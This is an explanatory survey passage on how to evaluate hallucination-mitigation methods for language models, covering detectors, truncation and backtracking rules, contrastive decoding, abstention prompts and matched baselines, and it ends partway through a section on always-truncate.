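# Evaluating hallucination mitigation against vanilla generation and simple detect-then-act baselines

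## What happens when a system detects a hallucination and acts on it?

Hallucination mitigation methods are meant to stop language models from making claims that are false or unsupported by the source they should follow. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews 116 works and sorts the methods by what they alter: the evidence given to the model, its internal states, the scores of candidate words, the claims in a draft, or the decision whether to answer. Many of these methods can run while the model is generating its answer. A separate detector scores the text as it appears, and when a false claim seems likely, the system ends the answer, goes back and rewrites, or lets the model continue. Some systems learn which action to take and when.

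It is fairly easy to show that such a system beats vanilla generation, in which the same model answers the same prompts with no detector and no intervention. The reason for the improvement is harder to establish, because a crude rule, such as stopping at the first warning, might have done just as well.

### How the text comes out

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At step $t$ it takes the prompt $x$ and everything it has written so far, $y_{<t}$, and computes a score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns this list of scores, $z_t$, into probabilities:

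$$p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \mathrm{softmax}(z_t)$$

A decoding rule then picks one token, the program appends it to the text, and the next step begins. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after some adjustment. Dividing the scores by a "temperature" below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely, and nucleus sampling limits the draw to the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a set total, such as 0.9.

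According to *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025), greedy decoding tends to produce repetitive text, while sampling produces more natural text but allows random errors. The decoding mode also affected detection in *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026), a study of reasoning models, where every detector did better on greedy output than on output sampled at a temperature of 0.5. A comparison that changes both the decoding mode and the intervention therefore gives little evidence about the intervention's effect.

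The main argument for acting on a hallucination while the answer is still being generated is that an early mistake can lead to others, because each token becomes part of the input for the tokens after it. Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, call this a snowballing effect and argue that correcting the answer afterward comes too late to prevent it.

### What counts as a hallucination

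Take a short biography that a model might write:

> Marie Curie grew up in Warsaw. She shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1905. She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911.

The physics prize came in 1903. If the upbringing, the two prizes and the two dates count as separate claims, four of the five are true, so the factual precision (the share of claims that are true) is 80%.

That count uses real-world facts as its reference. Suppose instead that the user had asked for a summary of an article that gave 1905 by mistake. Then 1905 would be faithful to the source, and 1903, though true, would be unsupported. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces this split through the history of the term. Machine translation researchers first used it for output unrelated to the source text, summarisation researchers used it for anything the document did not support,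 and later work widened it to falsehood in general. The paper proposes specifying, for every test, what the reference is and which source takes precedence when two conflict.

Evaluations also differ in how they treat claims that can't be verified. Liu and colleagues would mark them as unknown and exclude them from the count. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, treated a name or date as hallucinated whenever a web search found too little evidence to confirm it. A correct date too obscure for a search to confirm therefore counts as a hallucination only under the second scheme, and a result such as "40% fewer hallucinations" means little unless the reader knows which scheme was used.

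### From a score to a flag

The loop runs as follows.

1. The model writes a token, or a phrase.
2. The detector gives it a score for how likely it is to be a hallucination.
3. If the score crosses a threshold, the system raises a flag.
4. A rule picks an action.
5. Generation resumes from whatever text the action has left, or it ends.

Detectors differ mostly in the evidence they use. Those that need the least compute use the model's own token probabilities, on the assumption that a low-probability token is more likely to be wrong. Others sample several answers and measure how much their meanings differ. A third group looks up each claim, which is too slow for live use when one sentence can contain dozens of claims.

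A probe reads the model's internal activations. As the model processes token $i$, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the hidden state $h_i$. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers at one layer and squashes it into a value between 0 and 1:

$$p_i = \sigma(w^\top h_i + b)$$

The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ are learned from labelled examples. Obeso and colleagues created their labels by having a second language model with web search check the names, dates and citations in thousands of long answers. A human annotator rechecked 50 of the labels and agreed with 84% of them, so the training labels were somewhat noisy. The score for each name or date is the highest score among its tokens, because the error may be in only one of them, such as the last digits of "1905".

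At a given threshold, a detector's precision is the share of its flags that fall on real hallucinations, its recall is the share of hallucinations it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of true claims it flags. The best probes in that study reached about 70% recall on long answers at a false-alarm rate of 10%. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 names and dates are false. The probe would flag 70 of the false ones and 90 of the 900 true ones, so its precision would be 70 out of 160, or 44%. If a system acted on every flag, more than half of its interventions would be on true claims.

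The detection threshold trades precision against recall, and its numerical value has no meaning apart from the detector. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used a threshold of 0.7 and measured 85% precision and 56% recall. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (Badu, 2026), a single-author preprint, used 0.70 with a different detector and reported 71.8% precision and 68.4% recall. Lowering a threshold can also remove correct content. When *Generate, but Verify* (Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) cut the threshold tenfold in a system that describes images, the share of mentioned objects that were absent from the image fell from 6.0% to 4.0%, but coverage of the objects present fell from 52.2% to 26.9%.

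Whether a probe is worth using depends on the task. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that output confidence matched or beat a probe in every model above 410 million parameters, and reserved the probe for cases where a flag must come before any text is generated. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe did better on long answers. On a 70-billion-parameter model, their linear probe had an AUC of 0.87, against 0.71 for the sampling method. (AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random hallucination above a random true claim.) But confidence is competitive when the answer is a single fact. On short trivia questions with a smaller model, token entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, scored 0.94 against 0.92 for their linear probe.

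### What the rule can do with a flag

Suppose the detector flags "1905" in the biography. Badu's detector typically crossed its threshold about one token after an error began, so the false date may already be in the text when the rule is applied.

It can *continue*. The biography stays as it is, with four true claims out of five.

The system can *truncate* the answer, ending it at the flagged point. If the rule also deletes the date, this leaves "Marie Curie grew up in Warsaw. She shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in". Both remaining claims are true, so precision rises to 100%, but the reader gets an incomplete sentence and no mention of the chemistry prize.

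The system can *backtrack*, deleting text to an earlier point and generating again. The model may then write the correct year, 1903, or leave out the year and mention Pierre Curie instead, before going on to the chemistry prize. It may also write another wrong year, such as 1904, or repeat 1905. *Monitoring Decoding* (2025) gives an example in which replacing a single token, "24", with "It" made a false response accurate. Wu and colleagues go back to the last phrase that their model marked as confident, and further if repeated attempts fail.

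The system can *correct* or *retract* the claim in the text. If a date is false, for example, it stays visible and the model adds "in fact this was 1903" or says that it is unsure of the year. Prasad and colleagues prompt the model, in a side conversation, to decide whether to maintain, retract or correct each flagged claim. Of the hallucinations their monitor caught, the system fixed 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%.

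The system can also *abstain*, replacing the whole answer with "I don't know". Obeso and colleagues did this on short factual questions as soon as any token scored too high. The remaining answers were more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers, which they judged impractical. Huang observes that abstention can raise measured accuracy just as a successful correction can, even though it withholds information that the correction would preserve.

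All of this assumes the flag was correct. If the detector had flagged "1911" instead, truncation would have removed a true date, and backtracking might have replaced it with a false one.

In the simplest case, a detect-then-act baseline, the system takes the same action each time it flags a hallucination. A learned policy instead chooses among several actions based on the state of the text. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives an example from reasoning tasks. A trained model estimates where an argument went wrong and how likely the argument is to recover on its own. A controller uses these estimates to choose one of three strengths of intervention, the weakest of which leaves the text unchanged.

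### Where a gain can come from

Suppose 81% of claims are true under a learned policy and 70% under vanilla generation, at equal coverage. If a rule that backtracks at every flag reaches 80% with the same model and detector, the learned choice adds only one of the eleven points. The other ten come from parts that require no policy training. Four parts can contribute to the result: the base model, the detector, the action itself, and the choice of when to take which action. Comparing the policy only with vanilla generation attributes all of their contributions to that choice.

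The benefit of acting on a detected hallucination depends on the base model. In *MEMENTO* (2026), a study of agents that work through long documents, the same rule of retrying low-confidence answers added 4.3 points for an untrained model, 12.5 after supervised training and 1.0 after reinforcement learning. Because the detector was the model's own confidence, training changed the detector as well as the base model. Late in reinforcement learning, the model flagged only 30–40% of its wrong answers.

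*ROM* (2026) separates the effect of the detector from that of the action more cleanly, though it targets overlong reasoning rather than hallucination. With the actions held fixed, replacing its trained detector with a simple confidence trigger lowered accuracy by 20 to 23 points. Removing the step that backs up to a coherent stopping place lowered accuracy by one point, or three of 300 reasoning traces, which is too small a difference to support a conclusion. A good detector also does not guarantee a good outcome. In *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026), one agent's success rate fell by 26 points when a failure detector with an AUC of 0.94 triggered interventions.

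Prasad and colleagues come closest to fully explaining a gain in factuality. They trained a model by reinforcement learning and reduced hallucinations by 58%. Ten percentage points of that came from the trained model hallucinating less without any intervention, and 13 came from repairing flagged claims. The other 35 came from leaving the repairs in the text, which seems to have made the model more cautious in what it wrote next (it also made about 7% fewer claims). When the original model was used with the same monitor and its repairs were left in the text, hallucinations fell by about 31%, roughly half of the full reduction, without any extra training.

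Each baseline below removes or replaces one part, so that its contribution shows up as a difference between two runs.

| Baseline | How it works | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla generation | Original model, same prompts, no detector, no intervention | No single part: the gap to the tested system contains all four |
| Trained model left alone | New weights, intervention switched off | The base model, by comparison with vanilla generation |
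| Constant intervention | The same action at every step, with no detector | The detector's timing, by comparison with the same action taken only at flags |
| Simple detector | Output confidence in place of the probe, same actions | The quality of the detector |
| Detect-then-truncate | Ends the answer at every flag | The choice among actions, measured against the cheapest fixed rule |
| Detect-then-backtrack | Rewrites at every flag | The choice among actions, measured against a fixed repair; by comparison with detect-then-truncate, the action itself |
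| Detect-then-abstain | Replaces the answer at the first flag | How much of the gain comes from answering less |
| Matched random baseline | Random decisions that use each action as often as the tested policy does | Whether the choice depends on the state of the text or only on the mix of actions |
| Oracle | Access to the truth, always the best available action | The room left for a better choice |

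Few published tests run more than a handful of these comparisons. *HALMES* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes more than most, on image description. It intervenes with contrastive decoding, which lowers the score of tokens that a deliberately distorted input makes more likely. On 100 images, averaged over five versions of contrastive decoding, 14.45% of mentioned objects were hallucinated with no intervention, 13.11% with constant intervention and 12.29% with intervention triggered by a detector. The study also tested random and periodic intervention at a matched rate. Constant intervention achieved about three-fifths of the detector-triggered system's gain over vanilla generation without needing a detector. The system only switches one action on or off, so the experiment does not test choosing among several.

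Differences in compute can make the comparison in any row of the table misleading. A system that backtracks gets second attempts that a single pass does not, so Huang asks that such comparisons match the number of tokens or the time spent.

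## What should count as doing nothing?

Vanilla generation still requires a prompt, a decoding rule and a length limit, and each affects how many false claims the model makes. If the tested system and its baseline differ in any of these, the measured gain includes the effect of that difference.

| Setting | What the vanilla run should use |
|---|---|
| Model | The original weights, at the same numerical precision |
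| Prompt | The tested system's prompt, word for word, including any instruction about uncertainty |
| Retrieved text | The same passages in the same order |
| Length limit | The same maximum number of tokens, with actual lengths reported |
| Stop rule | The same end marker and stop phrases, except for stops that the intervention itself causes |
| Decoding | The same rule and temperature, plus a second run with greedy decoding |
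| Seeds | The same random seeds, several per prompt |

Some systems look up documents only after they flag a claim. A vanilla run without those documents shows what the model does alone. A second vanilla run with the documents already in the prompt is also useful, because the documents may account for the whole gain.

Sampled answers vary from run to run, so comparisons depend on the random seed. With a shared seed, the vanilla answer and the tested system's answer can be identical up to the first flag. After that they diverge, and separating the effect of the intervention from chance requires averaging over several seeds.

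The length limit has a large effect on image description, which is usually scored with CHAIR. This metric compares the objects a caption mentions with those annotated in the image. CHAIR-I is the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image, and CHAIR-S is the share of captions that mention at least one absent object. Longer captions have more chances to include one. *Beyond Single Models* (2025) reports that raising the limit from 64 to 512 tokens changed CHAIR scores substantially. *SAKED* (2026) proposes a decoding method whose advantage over greedy decoding grew as the limit rose over the same range, so the choice of limit can make a method look weak or strong.

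Captions can differ in length even under the same token limit. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) describes a method that cut the average caption from 61.1 words to 29.6 and recall of the objects present from 0.78 to 0.70. The study then compared methods at limits of 64, 80 and 128 tokens, but a 30-word caption usually ends well before 64 tokens, so the baseline's captions could still be longer. The paper lists a fully length-matched comparison, with human judges of quality, as its most important missing control.

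### Why run both greedy decoding and sampling

A method can reduce errors simply by making sampling less random, which a comparison with a sampled baseline cannot detect. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucinations via Gradient-based Self-Reflection* (2025) tested one method under both sampling and greedy decoding on the hardest subset of POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half of which have the answer yes. On InstructBLIP, the method raised accuracy from 71.6% to 82.2% under sampling, but only from 79.8% to 82.5% under greedy decoding. Switching the vanilla model to greedy decoding alone raised accuracy by 8.2 points. On another model, mPLUG-Owl2, the method gained 11.7 points under either decoder, so the decoder's effect on one of these models does not predict its effect on the other.

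Greedy decoding is usually a harder baseline to beat than sampling, though sometimes only by a small margin. In *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026), a small model hallucinated in 34% of greedy answers, against 35% and 38% under two kinds of sampling. *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports one case in which vanilla nucleus sampling scored slightly higher than vanilla greedy decoding, 612 against 605 on a test of visual perception. That study compares its method with the vanilla model under greedy decoding, nucleus sampling and beam search. On the same test, the method gained 55 points under greedy decoding but only 17 under nucleus sampling, a difference that a single baseline would not have shown.

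*Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026) uses greedy decoding only to check that its gains do not depend on a favorable choice of temperature. Evaluations still need sampling because many deployed systems use it and because detectors that compare sampled answers have nothing to measure at a temperature of zero. Results from those detectors should still be compared with a greedy baseline, since a user could choose greedy decoding instead of the whole system.

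### A gain that came mostly from the decoder

Contrastive decoding shows how much can go wrong without that baseline. The idea behind it is that a model mentions absent objects out of habit: it expects a fork beside a plate whether or not the image shows one. At every step the program runs the model twice, once on the real image $v$ and once on a degraded input $v'$ that should leave the model more dependent on habit. It then subtracts the second set of scores from the first:

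$$z_t^{\mathrm{cd}} = (1+\alpha)\,z_t(v,x) - \alpha\,z_t(v',x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $\alpha$, often set to 1, controls the strength of the subtraction. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) degrades the image with noise. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) keeps the image but adds a misleading instruction, so the degraded pass uses an altered $x$. Self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps the original image and prompt but discards the most informative pieces of the image partway through the model's processing.

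Subtraction has a side effect. A token that is unlikely under the real image can still end up with a high score if it is even less likely under the degraded one. All three methods therefore use an "adaptive plausibility constraint", which allows only tokens whose probability under the real input is at least a fraction $\beta$ of the top token's:

$$\mathcal{V}_{\mathrm{head}} = \{\,y : p(y \mid v,x,y_{<t}) \ge \beta \max_w p(w \mid v,x,y_{<t})\,\}$$

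Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, give an example of the constraint's effect by itself. Asked whether an image contained a cell phone, a model assigned 91.2% probability to "no", which was correct, and 8.8% to "yes". Plain sampling would get the question wrong about one time in eleven. With $\beta$ at VCD's default of 0.1, the cutoff is 9.12%, so the constraint deletes "yes" and the model always answers correctly, without any help from the subtraction.

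The table combines their POPE results for one model, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, on questions about randomly chosen objects. COCO and GQA are two collections of images.

| Decoder | COCO accuracy | COCO "yes" share | GQA accuracy | GQA "yes" share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 83.6% | 39.8% | 83.8% | 45.6% |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 85.4% | 39.8% | 85.4% | 45.1% |
| VCD with sampling | 87.8% | 46.4% | 86.6% | 52.5% |
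| Plain greedy decoding | 87.1% | 39.2% | 89.4% | 45.5% |
| VCD with greedy decoding | 88.6% | 46.4% | 88.0% | 53.6% |

On GQA, VCD raises accuracy by 2.8 points when decoding is sampled but lowers it when decoding is greedy. Greedy decoding without VCD is also 2.8 points more accurate than sampling with VCD.

On COCO, VCD improves on greedy decoding by 1.5 points. Yin and colleagues trace this gain to a one-way shift in the answers. Noise makes objects hard to see, so the model mostly answers "no" on the noised image (its "yes" share on these questions was 28.2%). Subtracting that output pushes the final answer toward "yes". This helps on COCO because the vanilla model says "yes" too rarely there, but it lowers accuracy on questions where the model already says "yes" too often. On the hardest GQA subset, accuracy fell from 80.9% with greedy decoding to 78.0% with VCD.

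They then tried two tricks unrelated to hallucination. One added a line to the prompt telling the model to answer yes if possible, and the other changed the answer to "yes" whenever the two probabilities were close. On the COCO questions in the table, the tricks reached 87.6% and 89.6%, compared with 88.6% for VCD with the same greedy decoder.

The paper's claim that the constraint explains nearly all of the gain under sampling is too strong. The text reports an effect of about 2.5% for the constraint, but the GQA results show 1.2 to 1.6 points. Averaged over three models and three sets of questions, the constraint alone raised accuracy by 1.4 points and VCD raised it by 2.0. VCD scored higher in all nine comparisons, though sometimes by only a tenth of a point. Even equal scores would not prove the claim, because a method that reduces hallucinations and one that only raises scores could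 reach the same accuracy in different ways.

### Testing the mechanism

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, looked at the subtraction itself. On a yes/no question, everything depends on the margin $m$, the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". Contrastive decoding replaces it with

$$m^{\mathrm{cd}} = m(v) + \alpha\Delta, \qquad \Delta = m(v) - m(v')$$

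If the method works as intended, $\Delta$ should push false "yes" answers toward "no" and leave true ones alone. On 9,000 POPE questions, LLaVA-v1.5-7B gave about 260 false "yes" answers and 3,453 true ones. The researchers measured how well the shift separated the two groups by AUC, where 0.5 means no separation.

VCD scored 0.523, with a confidence interval that included 0.5, and it pushed 96.5% of the false answers further toward "yes". ICD scored 0.639, but its average shift was tiny compared with the typical margin and could rarely change an answer. SID scored 0.691 and pushed both true and false answers toward "yes", the true ones more strongly. The test was sensitive enough to find a real effect, since an artificial shift built to suppress false answers scored 0.88. The model's hidden states also contained the information it needed, since a probe could detect from the eighth layer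 onward whether the object was present.

Bendre and colleagues conclude that the correction is unrelated to hallucination at every layer. This fits VCD better than ICD and SID, whose AUC intervals exclude 0.5. SID's shift does carry some information about whether an answer is false. Bendre and colleagues dismiss the ICD and SID results partly because hallucination explains under 3% of the variation in the shifts. But only 7% of the "yes" answers were false, and with groups so unequal, even an AUC near 0.7 would typically correspond to about 3%.

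The constant control tests whether that information improves accuracy. The researchers replaced $\Delta$ with a single number for all 9,000 questions, which contains no information about any individual image. The best constant reached 86.86% accuracy, against 85.49% for greedy decoding, 85.04% for both VCD and ICD, and 85.89% for SID. They chose that constant using the same questions they scored it on, which slightly favours it. A fairer version, which uses each method's own average shift, raised VCD to 86.48% and SID to 86.43%, and lowered ICD to 84.93%. For VCD and SID, the variation from question to question therefore made the answers worse. SID has a small lead over greedy decoding in this data, but a constant shift gives a larger one.

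### From yes/no answers to captions

A caption involves many steps and many possible words, so the constraint is less able to turn sampling into greedy decoding. Bendre and colleagues found that, at the default $\beta$ of 0.1, LLaVA's constrained answers had a vocabulary overlap of 0.41 with its greedy answers, up from 0.34 with no constraint. Although the constrained and greedy answers were still far from identical, the constraint often had a large effect on hallucination. The table gives the percentage of 500 captions that mentioned at least one absent object (CHAIR-S).

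| Decoder | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD with sampling | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID with sampling | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Plain greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding has the lowest hallucination rate on every model. VCD includes the constraint but has higher rates than the constraint alone, which suggests that the subtraction does harm. SID does better, beating plain sampling on all three models and, on LLaVA, beating the constraint alone by 1.6 points. The results don't include coverage, so they don't show whether greedy decoding won partly by mentioning fewer objects.

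The researchers also replaced the contrastive adjustment with random Gaussian noise of matching average and spread, while keeping the constraint. On LLaVA, the noise version scored 51.4 where VCD scored 57.2, and 51.5 where SID scored 51.8. The noise contains no information about the image, yet this version scored about two points better than the constraint alone. This suggests that differences of this size, including SID's 1.6-point advantage, may come from run-to-run variation.

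A biased sample weakens one piece of their evidence. Among the object words that appeared in the captions, contrastive decoding had raised the scores of hallucinated ones more often than it had lowered them. But raising a word's score makes it more likely to appear, so the sample overrepresents raised scores. The researchers also examined the top ten candidates at each step, which avoids most of that problem. By their criterion, only SID on LLaVA showed the intended pattern, raising the scores of most real objects and lowering those of most hallucinated ones.

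That criterion is too strict, because softmax depends only on differences between scores. Raising every score by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, and raising the scores of real objects more than those of hallucinated ones still favors the real ones. SID shifted relative scores toward real objects on all three models. On InternVL3, for example, it raised the scores of real objects by 1.08 on average and those of hallucinated ones by 0.43. VCD showed no consistent pattern. The mechanism therefore has some support for SID and almost none for VCD, but greedy decoding beats both on captions.

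Other studies support this criticism of VCD. Yin and colleagues found that adding it to greedy decoding raised the share of captions with an absent object from 21.6% to 25.4%. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, VCD increased CHAIR-I at all three length limits. The criticism does not necessarily apply to every contrastive method. *Beyond Logits* (2026), which applies the contrast to the model's attention, reports that its method lowered a CHAIR score by 1.2 points and raised recall by 1.8 under greedy decoding. These gains are small, but less random decoding cannot explain them.

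### When the choice of baseline reverses the result

Hu and colleagues, whose detector switches contrastive decoding on and off, list nucleus sampling and beam search as the vanilla decoders in their main comparison. Beam search keeps several partial answers at each step and returns the one with the highest overall score. They give no greedy result there.

On the model InternVL3.5-8B, 30.0% of captions generated with beam search contained a hallucinated object, compared with 43.2% for nucleus sampling. When the five contrastive methods ran at every step, their rates ranged from 37.8% to 44.0%. All five look harmful compared with beam search, but three look helpful compared with nucleus sampling. Adding the detector brought the range to 35.6–38.4%, which is still worse than beam search and better than nucleus sampling.

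Beam search got its low figure by leaving out objects. Its captions covered 37.2% of the objects in the images, while nucleus sampling covered 66.9%. Among the objects each decoder mentioned, beam search had the higher error rate, 18.0% against 16.1%. All five contrastive methods had lower error rates than both decoders and covered about 68–70% of the objects. Changing either the baseline decoder or the score can therefore change whether the same outputs count as an improvement.

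Low coverage does not always explain a low hallucination rate. On Qwen3VL-8B, the two vanilla decoders covered nearly the same share of objects, 52.3% and 51.2%. All five contrastive methods still produced more captions with a hallucinated object than beam search, and four produced more than nucleus sampling. The contrastive methods again compared better on the per-object rate, where three of the five had lower rates than both baselines.

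### Asking the model to admit ignorance

A prompt that tells the model to say when it doesn't know is technically an intervention, so it cannot replace vanilla generation as the baseline. It should be included as a second baseline because it needs no detector or training, and anyone deploying a more complicated system could have tried adding that one sentence first.

In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) compared such an instruction, a gate that blocks doubtful answers, and the two combined. The gate computes a score from three quantities between 0 and 1: how much repeated answers agree ($A$), how stable the answer is when the question is rephrased ($P$), and what fraction of its words appear in the supplied text ($C$). An earlier version of the paper, *Hallucination as Misclassification*, appeared at a workshop of the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference.

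$$S = 1 - \frac{A + P + C}{3}$$

The gate blocks the answer when $S$ exceeds 0.55. The combined system abstains if either the model or the gate does. The main test had 50 questions, only ten of which had an answer in the supplied text. For the other forty, the text was missing, unhelpful or contradictory, or the prompt pressed the model to answer anyway, and the correct response was to abstain. Each cell below gives accuracy, which counts correct abstentions, followed by the hallucination rate. The last row follows from the design of the test.

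| Condition | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 50% / 50% | 62% / 38% | 70% / 30% |
| Instruction only | 94% / 6% | 98% / 0% | 98% / 0% |
| Gate only | 76% / 24% | 80% / 20% | 82% / 18% |
| Both | 96% / 4% | 98% / 0% | 98% / 0% |
| Always abstain | 80% / 0% | 80% / 0% | 80% / 0% |

Hintsanen concludes that near-zero hallucination required both mechanisms. The table doesn't support this for GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini, where the instruction alone did exactly as well as the combination. On GPT-3.5-turbo, the combination was ahead by two points, or one question out of 50, and it needs about 22 model calls per query. Hintsanen proposes that the gate adds nothing if a larger test finds no reduction in hallucination below the instruction alone. The current test already found no such reduction on two of the three models.

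The gate's one advantage was that it let through all ten answerable questions on every model, while the instruction made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini refuse one of the ten. The gate's main weakness was contradictory sources. Both GPT-4o models picked one side and repeated it confidently, so the gate passed 70% of those answers.

A second test used 100 questions with no supplied text and counted any answer as a hallucination. With the instruction, the two newer models abstained on every question, but GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on only 62. The gate blocked at least 98 on every model. This is the best evidence for the gate, but the design helps it because $C$ is always zero without text, so every answer starts closer to the threshold. A rule that always abstained would score 100% here. On GPT-4o-mini, the combined system answered two questions, while the instruction alone answered none. Since the combined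 system abstains whenever either part does, this difference probably comes from fresh random samples, which suggests that a one-question difference means little.

All three models are old, but work on other models also supports the prompt as a baseline. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that a system prompt increased abstention in both standard and reasoning models without a significant rise in unwarranted refusals. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which tests questions about images and documents, a prompt to reason step by step and abstain if necessary outperformed the other single-model baselines. The study treats this prompt as the baseline that systems of cooperating models must beat to justify their cost. Asking for a confidence rating worked much worse. With only the lowest rating counted as an abstention, the model abstained on 14 of 253 unanswerable questions.

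A prompt can also make a model refuse questions it could have answered. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) collected questions on which models chose "Unknown" when the prompt offered it, then repeated the questions without that option. The models answered about 66% correctly, where guessing would give 50%. When asked why they had abstained, they almost always said the question was unanswerable. Part of a prompt's apparent gain in factuality can therefore come from withholding correct answers, and how many are withheld may depend on the wording. Hintsanen tried only one wording, so another could have raised or lowered the instruction-only results.

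## How are always-truncate and always-backtrack built?

Each time the detector raises a flag, always-truncate ends the answer, while always-backtrack deletes some text and tries again. Comparing a method with these fixed rules helps isolate the value of choosing among actions, which a comparison with vanilla generation can't do.

### Two meanings of "always"

"Always" could mean intervening at every step, regardless of the detector's score, or intervening every time the detector raises a flag. If the baselines intervened at every step, truncation would end each answer at its first token, and backtracking would delete each token as it appeared. Intervening regardless of the score only makes sense for milder actions, such as contrastive decoding, or on a schedule that ignores the content of the text.

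*ROM*, the study of overlong reasoning, tests such a schedule on two models. The researchers cut the reasoning at a fixed point, chosen to keep the same amount of reasoning as their detector-triggered system, and then asked for a final answer using the same wording as that system. Relative to vanilla generation, the fixed cuts lowered accuracy by 4.8 to 15.0 points, while the detector's cuts raised it by 0.3 to 9.5 points. The detector's timing clearly helped, but this comparison can't show whether a different action at the same moments would have worked better.

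A learned policy is supposed to pick the right action for each flag, so its natural baselines are rules that take the same action at every flag. A policy that can continue, truncate or backtrack would match vanilla generation if it always continued, and one of the fixed rules if it always truncated or always backtracked. Any advantage over the best of these baselines should therefore come from choosing different actions at different flags.

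That reasoning only holds if the fixed rules copy the policy's actions. If the policy backtracks one sentence and allows three retries, always-backtrack should do the same. A policy that can go back either a sentence or a paragraph needs a fixed rule for each distance. Any text the system adds after acting should match too. *ROM* gave rival methods that cut reasoning short the same final-answer cue at their own stopping points.

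### The same detector, with a tuned threshold

If the policy uses a good probe and always-truncate uses raw token probabilities, the policy may perform better only because its flags are more accurate. Both therefore need the same detector, along with any change it makes to the model.

A linear probe only reads the hidden states, so it doesn't change what the model writes. But the best probes of Obeso and colleagues came with LoRA adapters, small sets of trained weights added to the model's layers, which can alter the output. Without a strong enough penalty for changing the output, an adapted Llama-3.1-8B won only 35.9% of comparisons with the original model on general answer quality, and its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 70.9% to 63.4%. A penalty on divergence from the original output raised these figures to 52.8% and 71.2%. If the policy runs on an adapted model,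 the fixed rules should too.

Each fixed rule should get its own threshold, tuned on validation prompts that appear in neither the training set nor the test set. Suppose the detector flags any score above 0.5, but the policy learns to continue whenever the score is below 0.8. The policy has in effect raised the threshold, which is possible for always-truncate without any training. Comparing the two at 0.5 would count that change as an advantage of the policy. A second run of each rule at the policy's threshold is still useful, because it shows how much the tuning contributed.

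Always-truncate will often need a higher threshold than always-backtrack, because a single false alarm ends the answer. In the earlier example, a probe flags 160 of every 1,000 names and dates, including 10% of the true ones. If the flags fall independently, always-truncate gets through about five names and dates on average before it stops. An answer with 30 names and dates, all correct, would finish only 4% of the time. For 90% of such answers to finish, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.35%, so a threshold that looks reasonable in a table of detector results can be useless for truncation.

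The right threshold can also depend on how often the detector runs. In *HALLUCANA*, Li, Dayanik and colleagues (2024) describe a system that checks possible continuations before committing to one. They tuned its thresholds on biographies of 183 people and tested it on 500 others. They gave one check a more lenient threshold because it runs repeatedly during an answer.

The system normally runs this check only where the model is uncertain about the next token. When the researchers ran it at every step on the 183 development cases, the number of people who got a biography fell from 89 (48.6%) to 30 (16.4%). The biographies also became shorter, averaging 10.5 facts instead of 14.8. The share of supported facts rose by only 2.7 points, and Li and colleagues note that the first facts in a biography tend to be easier anyway. A threshold that works for occasional checks can be far too strict when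 the check runs at every step.

Tuning also needs to account for coverage, for example by maximizing precision while keeping at least 80% of the true claims. Tuning for precision alone would favor a threshold that stops almost every answer early, since a very short answer has few chances to be wrong.

### Always-truncate

The rule takes only a few lines.

```
text = ""
while text is unfinished:
    text = text + next_token(prompt, text)
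    if detector(prompt, text) > threshold:
        text = cut(text)         # back to a token, claim or sentence
        return text + notice     # the notice may be empty
return text
```

Most of the design choices are in `cut`, the rule that decides where to cut the answer. In the Marie Curie biography, the full answer contained four true claims and one false one, that she shared the physics prize in 1905. If the detector flags "1905", the rule could cut at any of three places.

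| Cut | What remains | True claims kept |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flagged token | "Marie Curie grew up in Warsaw. She shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in" | 2 |
| Before the flagged claim | "Marie Curie grew up in Warsaw. She shared the Nobel Prize in Physics." | 2 |
| Before the flagged sentence | "Marie Curie grew up in Warsaw." | 1 |

All three cuts have perfect precision, but they differ in coverage and readability. Cutting at the token is the simplest to program, but it leaves an unfinished sentence, and if the detector's flag comes one token late, the false date stays in the answer. Cutting at the claim gives the best result here, but the program has to work out where the claim about the date begins, because nothing in the token sequence marks that point. Cutting at the sentence needs only punctuation and tolerates a slightly late flag, but it also removes any true claims in the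 same sentence.

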